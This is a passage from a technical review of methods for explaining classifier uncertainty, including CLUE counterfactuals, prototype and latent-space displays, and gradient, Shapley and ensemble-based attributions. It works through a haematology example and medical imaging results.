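3. Run the classifier on the decoded image and compute the loss.
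4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z, working back through the classifier and the decoder, and move z a short way in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops falling, for at most 35 rounds.
6. Decode the final z and display how the result differs from the original.

For images, Antorán and colleagues multiply each pixel's difference by its own absolute value. This fades small differences and keeps the sign, so the viewer can see where the search added or removed ink. A CLUE can therefore show what is missing from the image, such as the stroke that would close a loop. For records, they highlight a numerical entry only if it moved by at least 15 percentile points, and they highlight every change of category. These rules are meant to keep the decoder's small errors out of the explanation.

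### One doubtful case with several explanations

The effect of the weight and the starting position is easiest to see with a latent space of one dimension. Suppose the probability that a cell is immature is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−4x))

and the doubtful cell is at x = 0.1, where p is 0.60. The entropy there is 0.67 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. (One bit is 0.69 nats.) The loss is the entropy plus the weight times the distance from 0.1.

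With a weight of 0.3, moving right lowers the entropy by 0.38 per unit at first and raises the distance term by 0.3 per unit. The search therefore moves right and stops at about 0.98, where the two rates are equal. With a weight of 1, the search stays where it is, because the entropy never falls faster than about 0.90 per unit.

If the search starts at −0.1, it moves left, even though the program still measures the distance from 0.1. It settles near −0.98, where the classifier predicts with high confidence that the cell is mature.

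| Weight | Start | End | Probability of "immature" at the end | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.98 | 0.02 | 0.42 |

In the second row, the haematologist would get a blank explanation for a cell the model is very uncertain about, only because the developers set the weight too high. Antorán and colleagues choose the weight separately for each dataset so that the two parts of the loss are similar in size.

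The first and third rows both validly explain the same doubt, and their losses are close. If she saw only the first, she would learn what keeps the cell from being clearly immature, but not that a slightly larger change in the other direction would make it clearly mature. She might take the picture as evidence that the cell is immature. The search normally starts from the encoded case, which is often on the side of the predicted class, so a single counterfactual may tend to favour the label that is in doubt.

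A larger latent space can have many such end points. To find some of them, Antorán and colleagues add a little random noise to the starting position and repeat the search. For several doubtful digits, the results included clear examples of different digits, all resembling the original.

In their criminal justice example, a classifier that predicts reoffending was unsure about a woman over 45 who was charged with a felony and had one prior conviction. One search brought the uncertainty below the cut-off by changing the charge to a misdemeanour and removing the conviction. Another did so by leaving both of those alone and making her a man aged 25 to 45. A reader who saw only the first result would get quite a different idea of why the classifier was unsure from a reader who saw only the second. A further search changed her age and race but did not lower the uncertainty enough, so a program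 should check the final uncertainty before it displays a result.

### Diverse and faster versions

Random restarts are an unreliable way to find alternatives, since many end in nearly the same place and others end far from the case. In *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021) proposed three changes to CLUE.

The first, δ-CLUE, starts from random positions within a fixed radius of the encoded case and does not let the search leave that region. A larger radius allows lower uncertainty, but at the cost of bigger changes to the image. Many of the results were still redundant, so ∇-CLUE searches for a whole set at once (ten in their tests) and rewards the set for being spread out:

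loss of the set = average loss of its members − weight × diversity

This gave more varied sets with only a small rise in average uncertainty. One ambiguous digit, for example, could become a clear 7 or a clear 9. But these tests rewarded different positions in the latent space, so a set may leave out a plausible class. A haematologist choosing between two cell types would probably find one counterfactual for each type more useful than ten varied ones.

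The third version, GLAM-CLUE, learns one shift in the latent space that turns doubtful members of a class into clear ones, then applies it to every new case instead of running a new search each time. After 17.6 seconds of training, it took 0.024 seconds per image for doubtful images of the digit 4, compared with 4.68 seconds for CLUE. The resulting images were of similar quality, and the classifier labelled 98% of them as 4, compared with 87% for CLUE.

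The speed would help a developer who wants to survey thousands of doubtful cases. It matters less to a haematologist looking at one cell, who can wait five seconds. GLAM-CLUE also requires a target class, but in a doubtful case the correct class is unclear. Ley and colleagues suggest trying the shifts for the few most probable classes. They did not test any of the three versions with people.

### When the generator causes the difference

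The quality of the generator limits the quality of a CLUE. If the decoder cannot reproduce a detail of the original image, that detail is missing from the counterfactual and appears in the displayed difference, even if it is unrelated to the classifier's uncertainty.

Antorán and colleagues demonstrated this by weakening their generator. When they passed uncertain digits through a small variational autoencoder without any search, the entropy dropped considerably because the autoencoder replaced unusual strokes with ordinary ones. The CLUEs generated with this autoencoder had low uncertainty but contained many unnecessary changes. In the worst cases, they only highlighted areas with a large reconstruction error, as in the false alarms over fine blood vessels described in the previous section.

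Larger generators preserved more of the original uncertainty. They made smaller changes to produce CLUEs with about the same final entropy, so more of the remaining changes were related to the model's uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues therefore recommend a strong generator, and note that developers can train one on unlabelled images even when labelled ones are scarce. This approach is plausible for blood cells, since hospitals have far more images than expert labels, and CytoDiffusion has shown that a model can learn to generate realistic cells.

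The experiment also suggests a check that takes little compute. Before starting the search, the program can decode the starting position and compute its uncertainty. If it is already far below the original image's uncertainty, the generator has removed something that contributed to the uncertainty, and the explanation is unreliable for that case. The program could also display the difference between the first and last decoded images, which would leave out most of what the decoder cannot reproduce.

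But a better generator does not solve everything. In *Clarity*, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) tested a closely related search, which looks for an example that the classifier confidently assigns to a chosen class. When they used it to turn a 5 into a 1, it returned an arbitrary symbol that the classifier accepted as a 1 with a probability of at least 0.99. Replacing the classifier with an ensemble of 50 made little difference.

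They attribute the problem to a mismatch between the classifier and the latent space. A variational autoencoder uses most of its latent space for images like those in the training data and compresses the unrealistic images between classes into thin layers. A classifier trained on pixels can put its boundary anywhere among those unrealistic images, and its output changes abruptly there. As the search crosses a thin layer, the probability of the target class jumps from almost 0 to almost 1, so the search stops before reaching a realistic image.

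Theobald and colleagues address this by training an ensemble of classifiers directly on the latent positions, which makes the probabilities change more gradually and the counterfactuals look better. They acknowledge that the method therefore can't be used on a classifier that a hospital already has. The new classifiers also receive only what the encoder keeps, so they can't use any diagnostic detail lost in compression.

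### Counterfactuals without a generator

In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) do not use a generator. They argue that a generator takes effort to build and maintain, is poorly suited to some datasets and, if it is a variational autoencoder, is likely to produce blurry explanations. Instead, they use the uncertainty of an ensemble to keep the counterfactual realistic. Low epistemic uncertainty should mean that an image resembles the training data, and low aleatoric uncertainty that it is unambiguous.

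The method was designed to explain a prediction by changing the input until the model predicts a chosen class. It also suits uncertain cases, since a developer can run it once for each rival class. At each step, the program finds the feature with the most influence on the ensemble's average loss for the target class and changes it by a fixed amount. It stops when the ensemble gives the target class a high enough probability. The method doesn't need a separate entropy term, because a prediction that gives one class a probability of 1 has an entropy of 0.

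They measured realism by comparing how well two autoencoders rebuilt each counterfactual, one trained only on the target class and the other only on the original class. The score is the target-class autoencoder's error divided by the original-class autoencoder's error, so lower is better. The table compares their method with an earlier autoencoder-guided method and an adversarial attack, which alters an image to fool the classifier and isn't designed to keep it realistic.

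| Data | Schut and colleagues | Autoencoder-guided method | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.98 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Measurements of breast tumour cells | 0.89 | 2.81 | 1.06 |

The new method did best on both, though its lead over a deliberate attack was modest. On the tumour data, it changed the measurements about twice as much as the other methods. Schut and colleagues also got worse results from the autoencoder-guided method on these data than its inventors had reported. The score is calculated from reconstruction errors, which can be low even for images unlike anything in the training data.

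The method changes one pixel at a time, which makes the strokes rough. A more serious problem is that when Theobald and colleagues tried the same change from 5 to 1, it had still not produced a 1 after 500 steps, and the ensemble gave that class a probability of about 0.00001. They found that the method worked for some pairs of digits that are already similar.

The reasoning also has a gap, because an ensemble can be confident about cases far from its training data. In the one-dimensional example, the entropy keeps falling as x grows, even if no training cell has an x above 2. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) make the same point about linear models in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. A linear model's confidence rises with distance from the decision boundary, whether or not there are any data there.

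Sokol and colleagues propose constraining a counterfactual's aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately instead of relying on the total. A counterfactual with too much aleatoric uncertainty is in a region where the classes overlap, and one with too much epistemic uncertainty is in a region with few training cases. They also measure the average epistemic uncertainty around the counterfactual, which steers the search toward points well inside regions with enough training cases rather than at their edges. The method was competitive with many existing ones, but they tested it only on tabular data. It also needs reliable estimates of both types of uncertainty, which current methods do not fully provide.

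This approach seems reasonable for patient records, where a generator may add little, but for images the evidence favours searching a latent space, with the checks described above.

### Between two clusters or far from both

CLUE treats an unfamiliar case much like an ambiguous one. Given an image unlike the training data, it returns the closest familiar equivalent. If the haematologist's slide contains a cell type that the classifier has never seen, she might receive a picture of the changes that would make it look like a neutrophil. That could be useful if she knows the cell type is new to the classifier, but otherwise she may think she is looking at an odd neutrophil.

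To tell the two situations apart, she needs to know where the cell lies among known cells. Suppose a classifier measures the squared distance in latent space from a new cell to a typical example of each class, then applies a softmax to the negated distances to get probabilities. Suppose also that most training cells have a squared distance below 4 from the typical example of their own class.

| Squared distance to "immature" | Squared distance to "mature" | Probability of "immature" | Position |
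|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.99 | Among the immature cells |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | Between the two clusters |
| 30 | 30 | 0.50 | Far from both |
| 30 | 35 | 0.99 | Far from both |

The second and third rows have the same probabilities, though the second cell resembles both types and the third resembles neither. The fourth row is worse, because the classifier gives a near-certain prediction for a cell unlike any in its training data. Only the distances show that the third and fourth cells are unfamiliar.

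The simplest way to show a case's position in the latent space is to retrieve its nearest neighbours, the most similar training cases. Bhushan and colleagues train the encoder and classifier together so that similar-looking cases end up close to each other. Their system then compares the predicted label with the labels of the 10 or 50 nearest training cases. It reports "I know" if all of them match, "I may know" if only some do, and "I don't know" if none do. It also uses reconstruction error, and a poor reconstruction changes "I know" to "I may know".

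This approach is attractive mainly because an expert can look at the neighbours herself. If six of ten neighbouring cells are labelled immature and four mature, she can judge the cells by eye and may notice that some labels are wrong.

Neighbours were less useful for finding errors. Using neighbours alone, the system labelled 78% of ordinary clothing images "I know", and the classifier was right on 98.3% of those. A simple threshold on the class probabilities accepted 72% of the images, and the classifier was right on 98.7% of those.

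The rule also doesn't account for distance. Every case has ten nearest neighbours, however far away they are, so a cell from the last row of the table could have ten immature neighbours and be classed as "I know" if the decoder happened to rebuild it well. A display of neighbours should therefore include their distances and the normal distances for that class.

A prototype is a typical example of a class that the network learns during training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks*, Vadillo, Santana and colleagues (2024) give each class a distribution of prototypes, because examples of the same class can look different, as handwritten 4s do. To classify an image, the network draws many sets of prototypes and measures the distance from the image to each one, which gives a range of distances for every class.

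A case is ambiguous if the ranges for the two best classes overlap heavily, and unfamiliar if even the closest class is far away. Vadillo and colleagues express this distance as a share, which is easier to interpret than a raw distance. A value of 0.99 means that the image is at least as far from the prototypes of its predicted class as 99% of the training images of that class are.

For one badly written digit, the ranges for 4 and 9 overlapped almost completely. The network could decode its prototypes into images, and these included 4s and 9s that resembled the digit about equally. The closest prototypes of the predicted class support the label, and those of the rival class count against it. Such a display would show the haematologist which two classes are in doubt and what a good example of each looks like, although the network generates these examples and they are not real cells.

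The unfamiliarity measure also identified difficult cases. Vadillo and colleagues selected the images that scored above 0.99 and checked how often an older network with fixed prototypes misclassified them.

| Images | Share set aside | Older network's errors on these | Its errors on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3.0% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Clothing | 9.2% | 40% | 6.8% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 11.2% | 51% | 4.4% |

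This cut-off would have set aside about 1% of the test images if they had been distributed exactly like the training images. It set aside three to eleven times as many, even though the test images came from the same collections. A laboratory that sets such a cut-off on training data should expect more alarms than it planned for, and would do better to set it on separate cases. Vadillo and colleagues also found it hard to model prototypes in latent spaces with very many dimensions, and they tested the method only on small images.

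**Generative classifiers.** Unlike an ordinary classifier, which estimates the probability of each class given the image, a generative classifier estimates how probable the image is under each class. It can therefore give a low value for every class. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues, 2020) presents one for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Each class forms a round cluster in the classifier's latent space, and a photograph's position among the clusters determines its label.

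A decision map plots a photograph's position in the latent space. The horizontal axis runs through the centres of the two most probable classes, and the vertical axis shows how far the photograph is from that line. A typical photograph appears inside one cluster, an ambiguous one where two clusters overlap, and an unfamiliar one outside both. Because the map shows the quantities that produce the label, it does not depend on a separate explanation method.

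The distances between clusters also help explain uncertainty. The centres for "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" are so close that the expected uncertainty in classifying an image as one or the other is about 20%. Such uncertainty comes mostly from the similarity of the classes and only partly from the photograph. The same may be true of blood cells that mature gradually from one type into the next, which a haematologist would want to know before ordering a sharper image.

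The generative classifier was less accurate than a standard network, which classified 77.4% of the photographs correctly. When the developers tuned it purely for accuracy, it reached 76.3%, but that version was worse than chance at recognising damaged images, with an average AUROC of 0.44. A version that put more emphasis on modelling the images had an AUROC of 0.74, but its accuracy fell to 71.7%. In high-stakes work, a loss of more than five percentage points is a lot to accept for a better explanation.

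### How flat maps distort distance

A decision map shows one case and a few classes, but developers often want to see thousands of cases at once. For this they commonly use UMAP, a program that links each case to its nearest neighbours in the latent space and then arranges all the cases on a flat page so that linked cases stay close together.

*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) presents such a map for a classifier that separates new light sources in the sky from artefacts in telescope images. The uncertain cases lay along the boundary between the two classes. Different kinds of artefact, including misaligned images, faint signals and places where the software had subtracted too much light, gathered in different areas. A doubtful case's position on the map can help a developer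 choose a remedy, since a faint signal and a misaligned image call for different ones.

But a flat map cannot preserve all the distances. Four cell types can be equally far from one another in three dimensions, like the corners of a pyramid with four triangular faces, but not on a flat page. If we draw them as the corners of a square, the diagonals are 1.41 times as long as the sides, so the two pairs at opposite corners wrongly look less alike than the other pairs. Real latent spaces have tens or thousands of dimensions, which makes the problem much worse.

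UMAP is designed to preserve neighbourhoods, and Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues warn against reading much into distances across the whole map. They tried 20 combinations of settings and chose the one that best spread out the points. They describe this rule as a visual aid, not a measure of quality. For ensembles, they drew the map from one network's latent space, so it does not show how the other networks arrange the same cases.

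The distortion matters most for unfamiliar cases. UMAP links every case to some neighbours, however distant, so a cell that is far from all others in the latent space can appear at the edge of a cluster and look merely ambiguous. A map for experts should therefore show, next to each such case, its distance from other cases in the full latent space. Even that distance can mislead, because the encoder may place an unfamiliar cell close to familiar ones, and then no drawing of the latent space will show that the cell is unfamiliar.

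## Tracing uncertainty to features, regions and classes

A counterfactual shows the haematologist a clearer version of her cell, but not how much of the model's uncertainty comes from the nucleus. An attribution shows this by dividing the uncertainty score into shares for the pixels, entries or classes. egRUE divides a reconstruction error, which can be near zero even for an ambiguous cell. Other methods divide scores computed from the classifier's own probabilities, such as entropy or the disagreement within an ensemble.

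### Gradients of the score

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the uncertainty score with respect to each feature. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) computed separate gradients for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty and averaged their sizes over a test set. Their networks predicted numbers, not classes. In a test on artificial data, one input set the average outcome and another set the amount of noise. The gradients linked the first to epistemic uncertainty and the second to aleatoric uncertainty, as expected from the way the data were constructed.

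In their data on a ship's gas turbine, the temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor had the same values in every record, so the network's predictions hardly depended on them. Its epistemic uncertainty depended on them strongly, because the training data contained no other values. An explanation of the prediction would have left out both inputs, even though a change in either would have made the prediction unreliable.

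A gradient measures how a small change in a feature would affect the uncertainty score, which may have little to do with how much the feature contributes to the current score. For example, if a two-class classifier gives each class a probability of exactly 0.5, entropy is at its maximum and its gradient is zero for every pixel, so the map is blank for the most ambiguous cells.

### Choosing a baseline image

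Integrated gradients avoid this problem by following the score along a path from a baseline image to the real one:

share of a pixel = (its value − its baseline value) × average gradient along the path

The shares add up to the difference in entropy between the two images. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a classifier of dogs and cats. In one photograph that the classifier was uncertain about, the shares that raised the entropy were on a leash and a human hand. A person who saw that map could immediately disregard the uncertainty.

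Developers often use a black image as the baseline, which works badly. A black pixel in the real image has the same value as the baseline, so its share of the uncertainty is zero however much it affects the prediction. On a blood slide, the darkest parts of the nucleus would get almost no share. A white baseline has the same effect on white pixels. The path also runs through faded copies of the cell that resemble nothing in the training data, and their gradients add noise to the map. The classifier's prediction for the baseline image may be uncertain too. If a black image has an entropy of 0.9 bits and the cell has 1.0, the shares add up to only 0.1 bits and leave most of the uncertainty unexplained.

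Perez and colleagues replace the blank image with a counterfactual from a variational autoencoder. This counterfactual resembles the original and has the same predicted class, but the classifier is almost certain about it. The path runs through the autoencoder's latent space, so the images along it stay realistic. To test the shares, they blurred the parts of each image with the largest shares and measured how much of the entropy this removed. The table gives the reduction after blurring up to 5% of an image's information content.

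| Method | Handwritten digits | Smiles in photographs of faces |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, blank baseline | 51% | 8% |
| Counterfactual baseline, straight path | 87% | 18% |
| Counterfactual baseline, path through latent space | 87% | 32% |
| Difference between image and CLUE | 29% | 3% |

The better baseline accounts for all of the gain on digits, but the path also matters on faces. Because the baseline is always a clear example of the predicted class, the map may be biased towards the doubtful label, as a single counterfactual can be.

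Searching with the generator for every case makes this method slow. *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a faster method that needs neither a generator nor a baseline. In one backward pass through the networks, it divides the uncertainty among the class probabilities, passes those shares back to the raw scores, and spreads them over the pixels that influence each score. In tests on four sets of images, blurring up to 2% or 5% of the pixels reduced epistemic uncertainty by 61% on average with the faster method, compared with 54% for plain gradients and 39% for CLUE. CLUE did slightly better on digits at the 5% level.

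These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Integrated gradients with a blurred image as its baseline removed 52% of the uncertainty about digits in this study and 10% in the one by Perez and colleagues. The two groups measured different parts of the uncertainty and blurred the images differently.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues also made separate maps for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic maps marked parts of a digit that differed from the training data, while the aleatoric maps mostly marked outlines. Maps of total uncertainty looked much like the aleatoric maps because aleatoric uncertainty was usually far larger. A haematologist who saw only the total map might therefore see the cell's outline marked and miss the unusual feature inside it.

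### Shapley values of entropy

Wang, Joshi and colleagues require every share to be positive, so their maps can't show that one feature reduces uncertainty while another increases it. Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among cooperating players, can show both effects. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) treat the features as players and the change in entropy as the payoff. A feature's share is the average change in entropy when that feature becomes known, across every order in which the features could become known.

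Suppose a classifier uses two features of a cell, the shape of the nucleus (A) and the size of the cell (B).

| Known features | Probability of "immature" | Uncertainty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| A | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.9 |
| A and B | 0.76 | 0.8 |

If A becomes known first, the uncertainty changes by 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6. If A becomes known after B, the uncertainty changes by 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. A's share is the average of these two changes, −0.35. For B, the changes are −0.1 when it comes first and 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4 when it comes after A, so its share is +0.15. The two shares add up to −0.2, the total change from 1.0 to 0.8.

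B's share is positive because the cell's size conflicts with the shape of its nucleus. On its own, the size slightly favours "mature" and slightly lowers the uncertainty. But the shape strongly favours "immature", so adding the size to it moves the probability back towards 0.5. The haematologist can now look for a specific cause of the conflict, such as a badly spread smear that has distorted the cell. She could not have detected the conflict from the total of −0.2 alone, since two features that each removed 0.1 bits would give the same total.

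Computing these shares requires a rule for what the score would be if a feature were unknown. The table uses the uncertainty that remains when only some features are known. In their experiments, Watson and colleagues instead fill in the missing features with values from other cases and average the classifier's entropy over the results. Suppose the classifier is certain about every cell, and half the cells are immature. With no features known, the first rule gives 1 bit and the second gives 0. Under the second rule, the shares explain why this cell is more doubtful than the average cell, which is arguably closer to what the haematologist wants to know. But filling in values this way may produce combinations of features that no real cell could have.

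Watson and colleagues applied the method to a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive. The uncertainty about one review came from the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained". They also added a little noise to one feature in each of four datasets, two of them medical (breast cancer and diabetes). The altered feature received unusually large positive or negative shares of the uncertainty. This test is fair because they knew the source of the extra uncertainty, but it covers only one simple kind of fault.

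The method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, and with an ensemble it can explain epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. It takes a lot of computation because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. A record with 40 features has about a trillion combinations, so programs sample them and accept some error. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) extends the method to several predictions that depend on one another, as the grades of a patient's two eyes might.

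### When networks disagree about a feature

Developers who already have an ensemble can trace its uncertainty with less effort by explaining each network's prediction in the ordinary way and measuring how much the explanations vary. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) shows that this variation can account exactly for the variance of the ensemble's predictions, provided that the shares each explanation assigns to the input features add up to the network's output.

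The table shows two ensembles of two networks, with each network's output divided between features A and B.

| Ensemble | Network 1 | Network 2 | Variance of A's share | Variance of B's share | Interaction | Variance of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 1 | +2 | 4 |
| Second | 3 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

In both ensembles, the networks disagree equally about each of the two features. In the first, the disagreements are in the same direction, and this interaction doubles the variance. In the second, the disagreements cancel out, so the networks reach the same output for different reasons and the ensemble appears certain.

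Interactions between features can help explain uncertainty. During a storm in Germany in February 2020, an ensemble that forecast electricity prices was very uncertain, and Bley and colleagues traced this partly to high wind production combined with low demand at night. But a full list of interactions has an entry for every pair of features, which is too many to display for an image, so Bley and colleagues recommend showing only the variance of each feature's own share. For the second ensemble above, that display would show uncertainty where the score is zero.

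Even so, this simplified version did best in their tests. They removed features in order of their shares and plotted how quickly the variance fell, scoring each method by the area under the curve, where lower is better. Across seven datasets with numerical outcomes, the simplified version averaged 0.269, compared with 0.303 for sampled Shapley values, 0.333 for integrated gradients and 0.482 for plain gradients. Shapley values had the lowest score on one of the seven.

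In a more intuitive test, they trained five networks to classify faces as male or female after removing every photograph with eyeglasses. They then examined the 100 faces with glasses whose uncertainty fell most after later training on the missing photographs. The maps highlighted the glasses, and the highlighting faded after the extra training. A developer could use such maps to find which cells to add to a training set.

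The method needs an explainer that always produces the same output for the same input. It fails with explainers that rely on random sampling, because the sampling noise would look like disagreement among the networks, as Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) note in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, a framework for evaluating uncertainty attributions. The method also cannot capture aleatoric uncertainty, because there is no variance to divide when all the networks give a cell a probability of 0.5.

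*Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, 2023) explains uncertainty in numerical predictions by adding a second output to a single network, training it to predict the size of the noise, and applying an ordinary explainer to that output. The method captures only aleatoric uncertainty, but it requires no ensemble or generator, and on artificial data it found the sources of noise more reliably than CLUE did.

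### Missing and conflicting evidence in an image

Uncertainty about a region can come from missing evidence (vacuity) or conflicting evidence (dissonance). *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty* (Houston and Cosma, 2023) credits Sharma and Bilgic with this distinction and gives the clinical example of a patient with one feature that fits one diagnosis and another that fits a different one. Shapley values can reveal such a conflict between entries in a record. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) maps conflicting and missing evidence separately within an image.

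Their network gives each class an amount of evidence, which is zero or more, instead of a probability. With K classes:

S = total evidence + K

belief in a class = its evidence / S

vacuity = K / S

The beliefs and the vacuity add up to 1. Suppose there are two classes. With no evidence for either, S is 2 and the vacuity is 1. With 9 units of evidence for each, S is 20, each belief is 0.45 and the vacuity is 0.1. The class probabilities are 0.5 in both situations, so the entropy is the same. But the dissonance, which with two classes equals twice the smaller belief, is 0 in the first situation and 0.9 in the second.

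To make the maps, Jeong and colleagues first compute an ordinary attribution map for each class, with importance scaled from 0 to 1. The missing evidence at a pixel is

1 − sum of (belief in a class × importance of the pixel for that class)

A pixel has high conflict when its importance is high and similar for two classes that both have a belief above 0.1. For one photograph of a cat, the network's beliefs were 0.35 for "cat" and 0.37 for "dog", with a vacuity of 0.28 and a dissonance of 0.70. The conflict map highlighted the face and upper body, where cats and dogs look alike.

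They also tested brain scans with four grades of dementia. In their example, the beliefs were 0.49 for "very mild", 0.36 for "mild" and zero for the other two grades. The conflict is clinically plausible, since neighbouring grades are hard to separate. But the beliefs and the reported vacuity of 0.37 add up to 1.22, and the method requires them to add up to 1, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

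The conflict map seems more useful than the missing-evidence map. The formula gives a pixel that has no importance for any class a missing-evidence value of 1, even when the network is certain about the image. Blank glass next to a well-photographed cell would show up as missing evidence. Jeong and colleagues tested the maps by removing pixels and found, as they had expected, that removing pixels with little missing evidence raised the uncertainty more than removing pixels with a lot. A map that only marked the pixels that were unimportant to the network would pass the same test.

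The results also varied with the attribution method. Jeong and colleagues recommend FullGrad, which combines gradients from all of a network's layers, but it hardly separated important pixels from unimportant ones on the brain scans. In their removal test, the gap for missing evidence was 0.04 with FullGrad and 0.62 with integrated gradients. For conflicting evidence, the gaps were 0.02 and 0.38. Only 33 brain scans and five digits showed any measurable conflict, so these tests provide little evidence about the conflict map on such images.

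Jeong and colleagues acknowledge a more basic difficulty, which is that the method doesn't measure how much evidence each region would provide by itself. The network computes its beliefs from the whole image, and the method then spreads them over the pixels. A dog's face might be enough to identify it while its half-hidden body is not, but the map can't show this. They suggest dividing the image into 50 to 100 regions and running the network on each one, which would take correspondingly more computation.

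### Which classes are in doubt

To show which classes are in doubt, Toure and Stephens divide the epistemic uncertainty among them with a short formula:

contribution of a class = variance of its probability / (2 × its average probability)

The variance is calculated across the members of an ensemble or across repeated passes through a Bayesian network. The contributions add up to approximately the mutual information, in nats. The division by the average probability arises because the entropy curve bends more sharply near zero. The same amount of disagreement therefore counts for more in a class with a low average probability.

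Suppose half the networks in an ensemble give one set of probabilities for a retinal photograph and the other half give another.

| Class | First half | Second half | Average | Variance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.0016 | 0.0013 |
| Mild disease | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Severe disease | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.0016 | 0.0133 |

The contributions add up to 0.015 nats, close to the exact mutual information of 0.016. "Healthy" and "severe disease" have the same variance, but "severe disease" accounts for about nine tenths of the total, even though the label is "healthy".

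Toure and Stephens tested this on 39,970 retinal photographs from people screened for diabetic eye disease, using four grades of severity, the higher two of which require treatment. They ranked the photographs by different scores, referred the most uncertain to a doctor and let a Bayesian network classify the rest. They mainly measured the miss rate, which is the share of serious cases kept by the network that it wrongly placed in the two lower grades. The table shows the area under the curve of the miss rate across all referral rates, and the miss rate when the network keeps 80% of photographs.

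| Score used for referral | Area (lower is safer) | Serious cases missed at 80% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Larger contribution of the two serious grades | 0.285 | 30.2% |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 33.9% |
| Entropy | 0.604 | 40.1% |
| Variance of the serious grades, summed | 0.650 | 40.9% |

The area was 35% smaller than with mutual information, but it includes referral rates that few clinics could sustain. With 80% of cases kept, the improvement was under four percentage points, and the network still missed three in ten of the serious cases among them. Plain variance performed poorly, which supports dividing by the average probability, since the most serious grade had an average probability of only about 0.06.

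The advantage also depended on how the researchers estimated the uncertainty. With Monte Carlo dropout, the area was nearly the same for the class contributions (0.419) and mutual information (0.425). A related score did much better, at 0.197. This score is high when a safe class and a serious class both have large contributions and one gains probability as the other loses it from network to network. The related score also beat the class contributions with an ensemble of five networks, at 0.223 compared with 0.390, but it did worse with the Bayesian network, at 0.416. A clinic would have to test both scores on its own classifier.

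The formula is an approximation, and Toure and Stephens provide a check for cases where it may fail. More than 94% of photographs in the safe grades passed the check, but only 63% in the most serious grade did, so the formula is least dependable in the grade where an error would do the most harm.

A large contribution does not identify the correct diagnosis either. When the network mistook the most serious grade for healthy, the largest contribution came from the grade just below the true one. When it predicted that neighbouring grade instead, the contribution of "healthy" rose. The mutual information was nearly the same for both errors (0.024 and 0.027 nats), so the breakdown adds information that the total lacks. But a doctor should treat the class with the largest contribution as a possibility to examine, not as the likely answer.

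The breakdown helped less with detecting unfamiliar cases. A network trained on intensive-care patients had to distinguish them from newborns, and the sum of the contributions reached an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.802 for mutual information. The contribution of "death" alone reached only 0.740, because most of the change was in the contribution of "survival". A system that monitors only the dangerous class's contribution could therefore miss a patient unlike any in its training data.

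The training method also affects how well epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be separated. Toure and Stephens deliberately mislabelled some training images, which should raise the aleatoric estimate and leave the epistemic one roughly constant. This happened in networks they trained from scratch. But when they attached a Bayesian final layer to a pretrained network, the epistemic estimate changed by 0.8% to 2% for every 1% change in the aleatoric one. Developers who start from a pretrained network should therefore be wary of calling these contributions epistemic.

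*Not All Confusion Is Equal* (2026), a study of aircraft detection, also distinguishes between two reasons networks may disagree. The boundary between two classes may be contested, or one class may have collapsed, and a single value of mutual information can't separate the two cases. This finding is mainly useful to developers, because they can repair the model and a doctor seeing a patient can't.

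### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they require and in which part of the uncertainty they divide.

| Method | What it needs | Cost per case | Aleatoric and epistemic parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the score | Gradients | One backward pass per network | Separate, with an ensemble |
| Integrated gradients, blank baseline | Gradients | Many backward passes | Separate, with an ensemble |
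| Integrated gradients, counterfactual baseline | Gradients and a generative model | A search and many backward passes | Separate, with an ensemble |
| Wang, Joshi and colleagues' method | Gradients and an ensemble | One backward pass per network | Separate |
| Shapley values of entropy | Class probabilities and reference cases | Very many runs of the classifier | Separate, with an ensemble |
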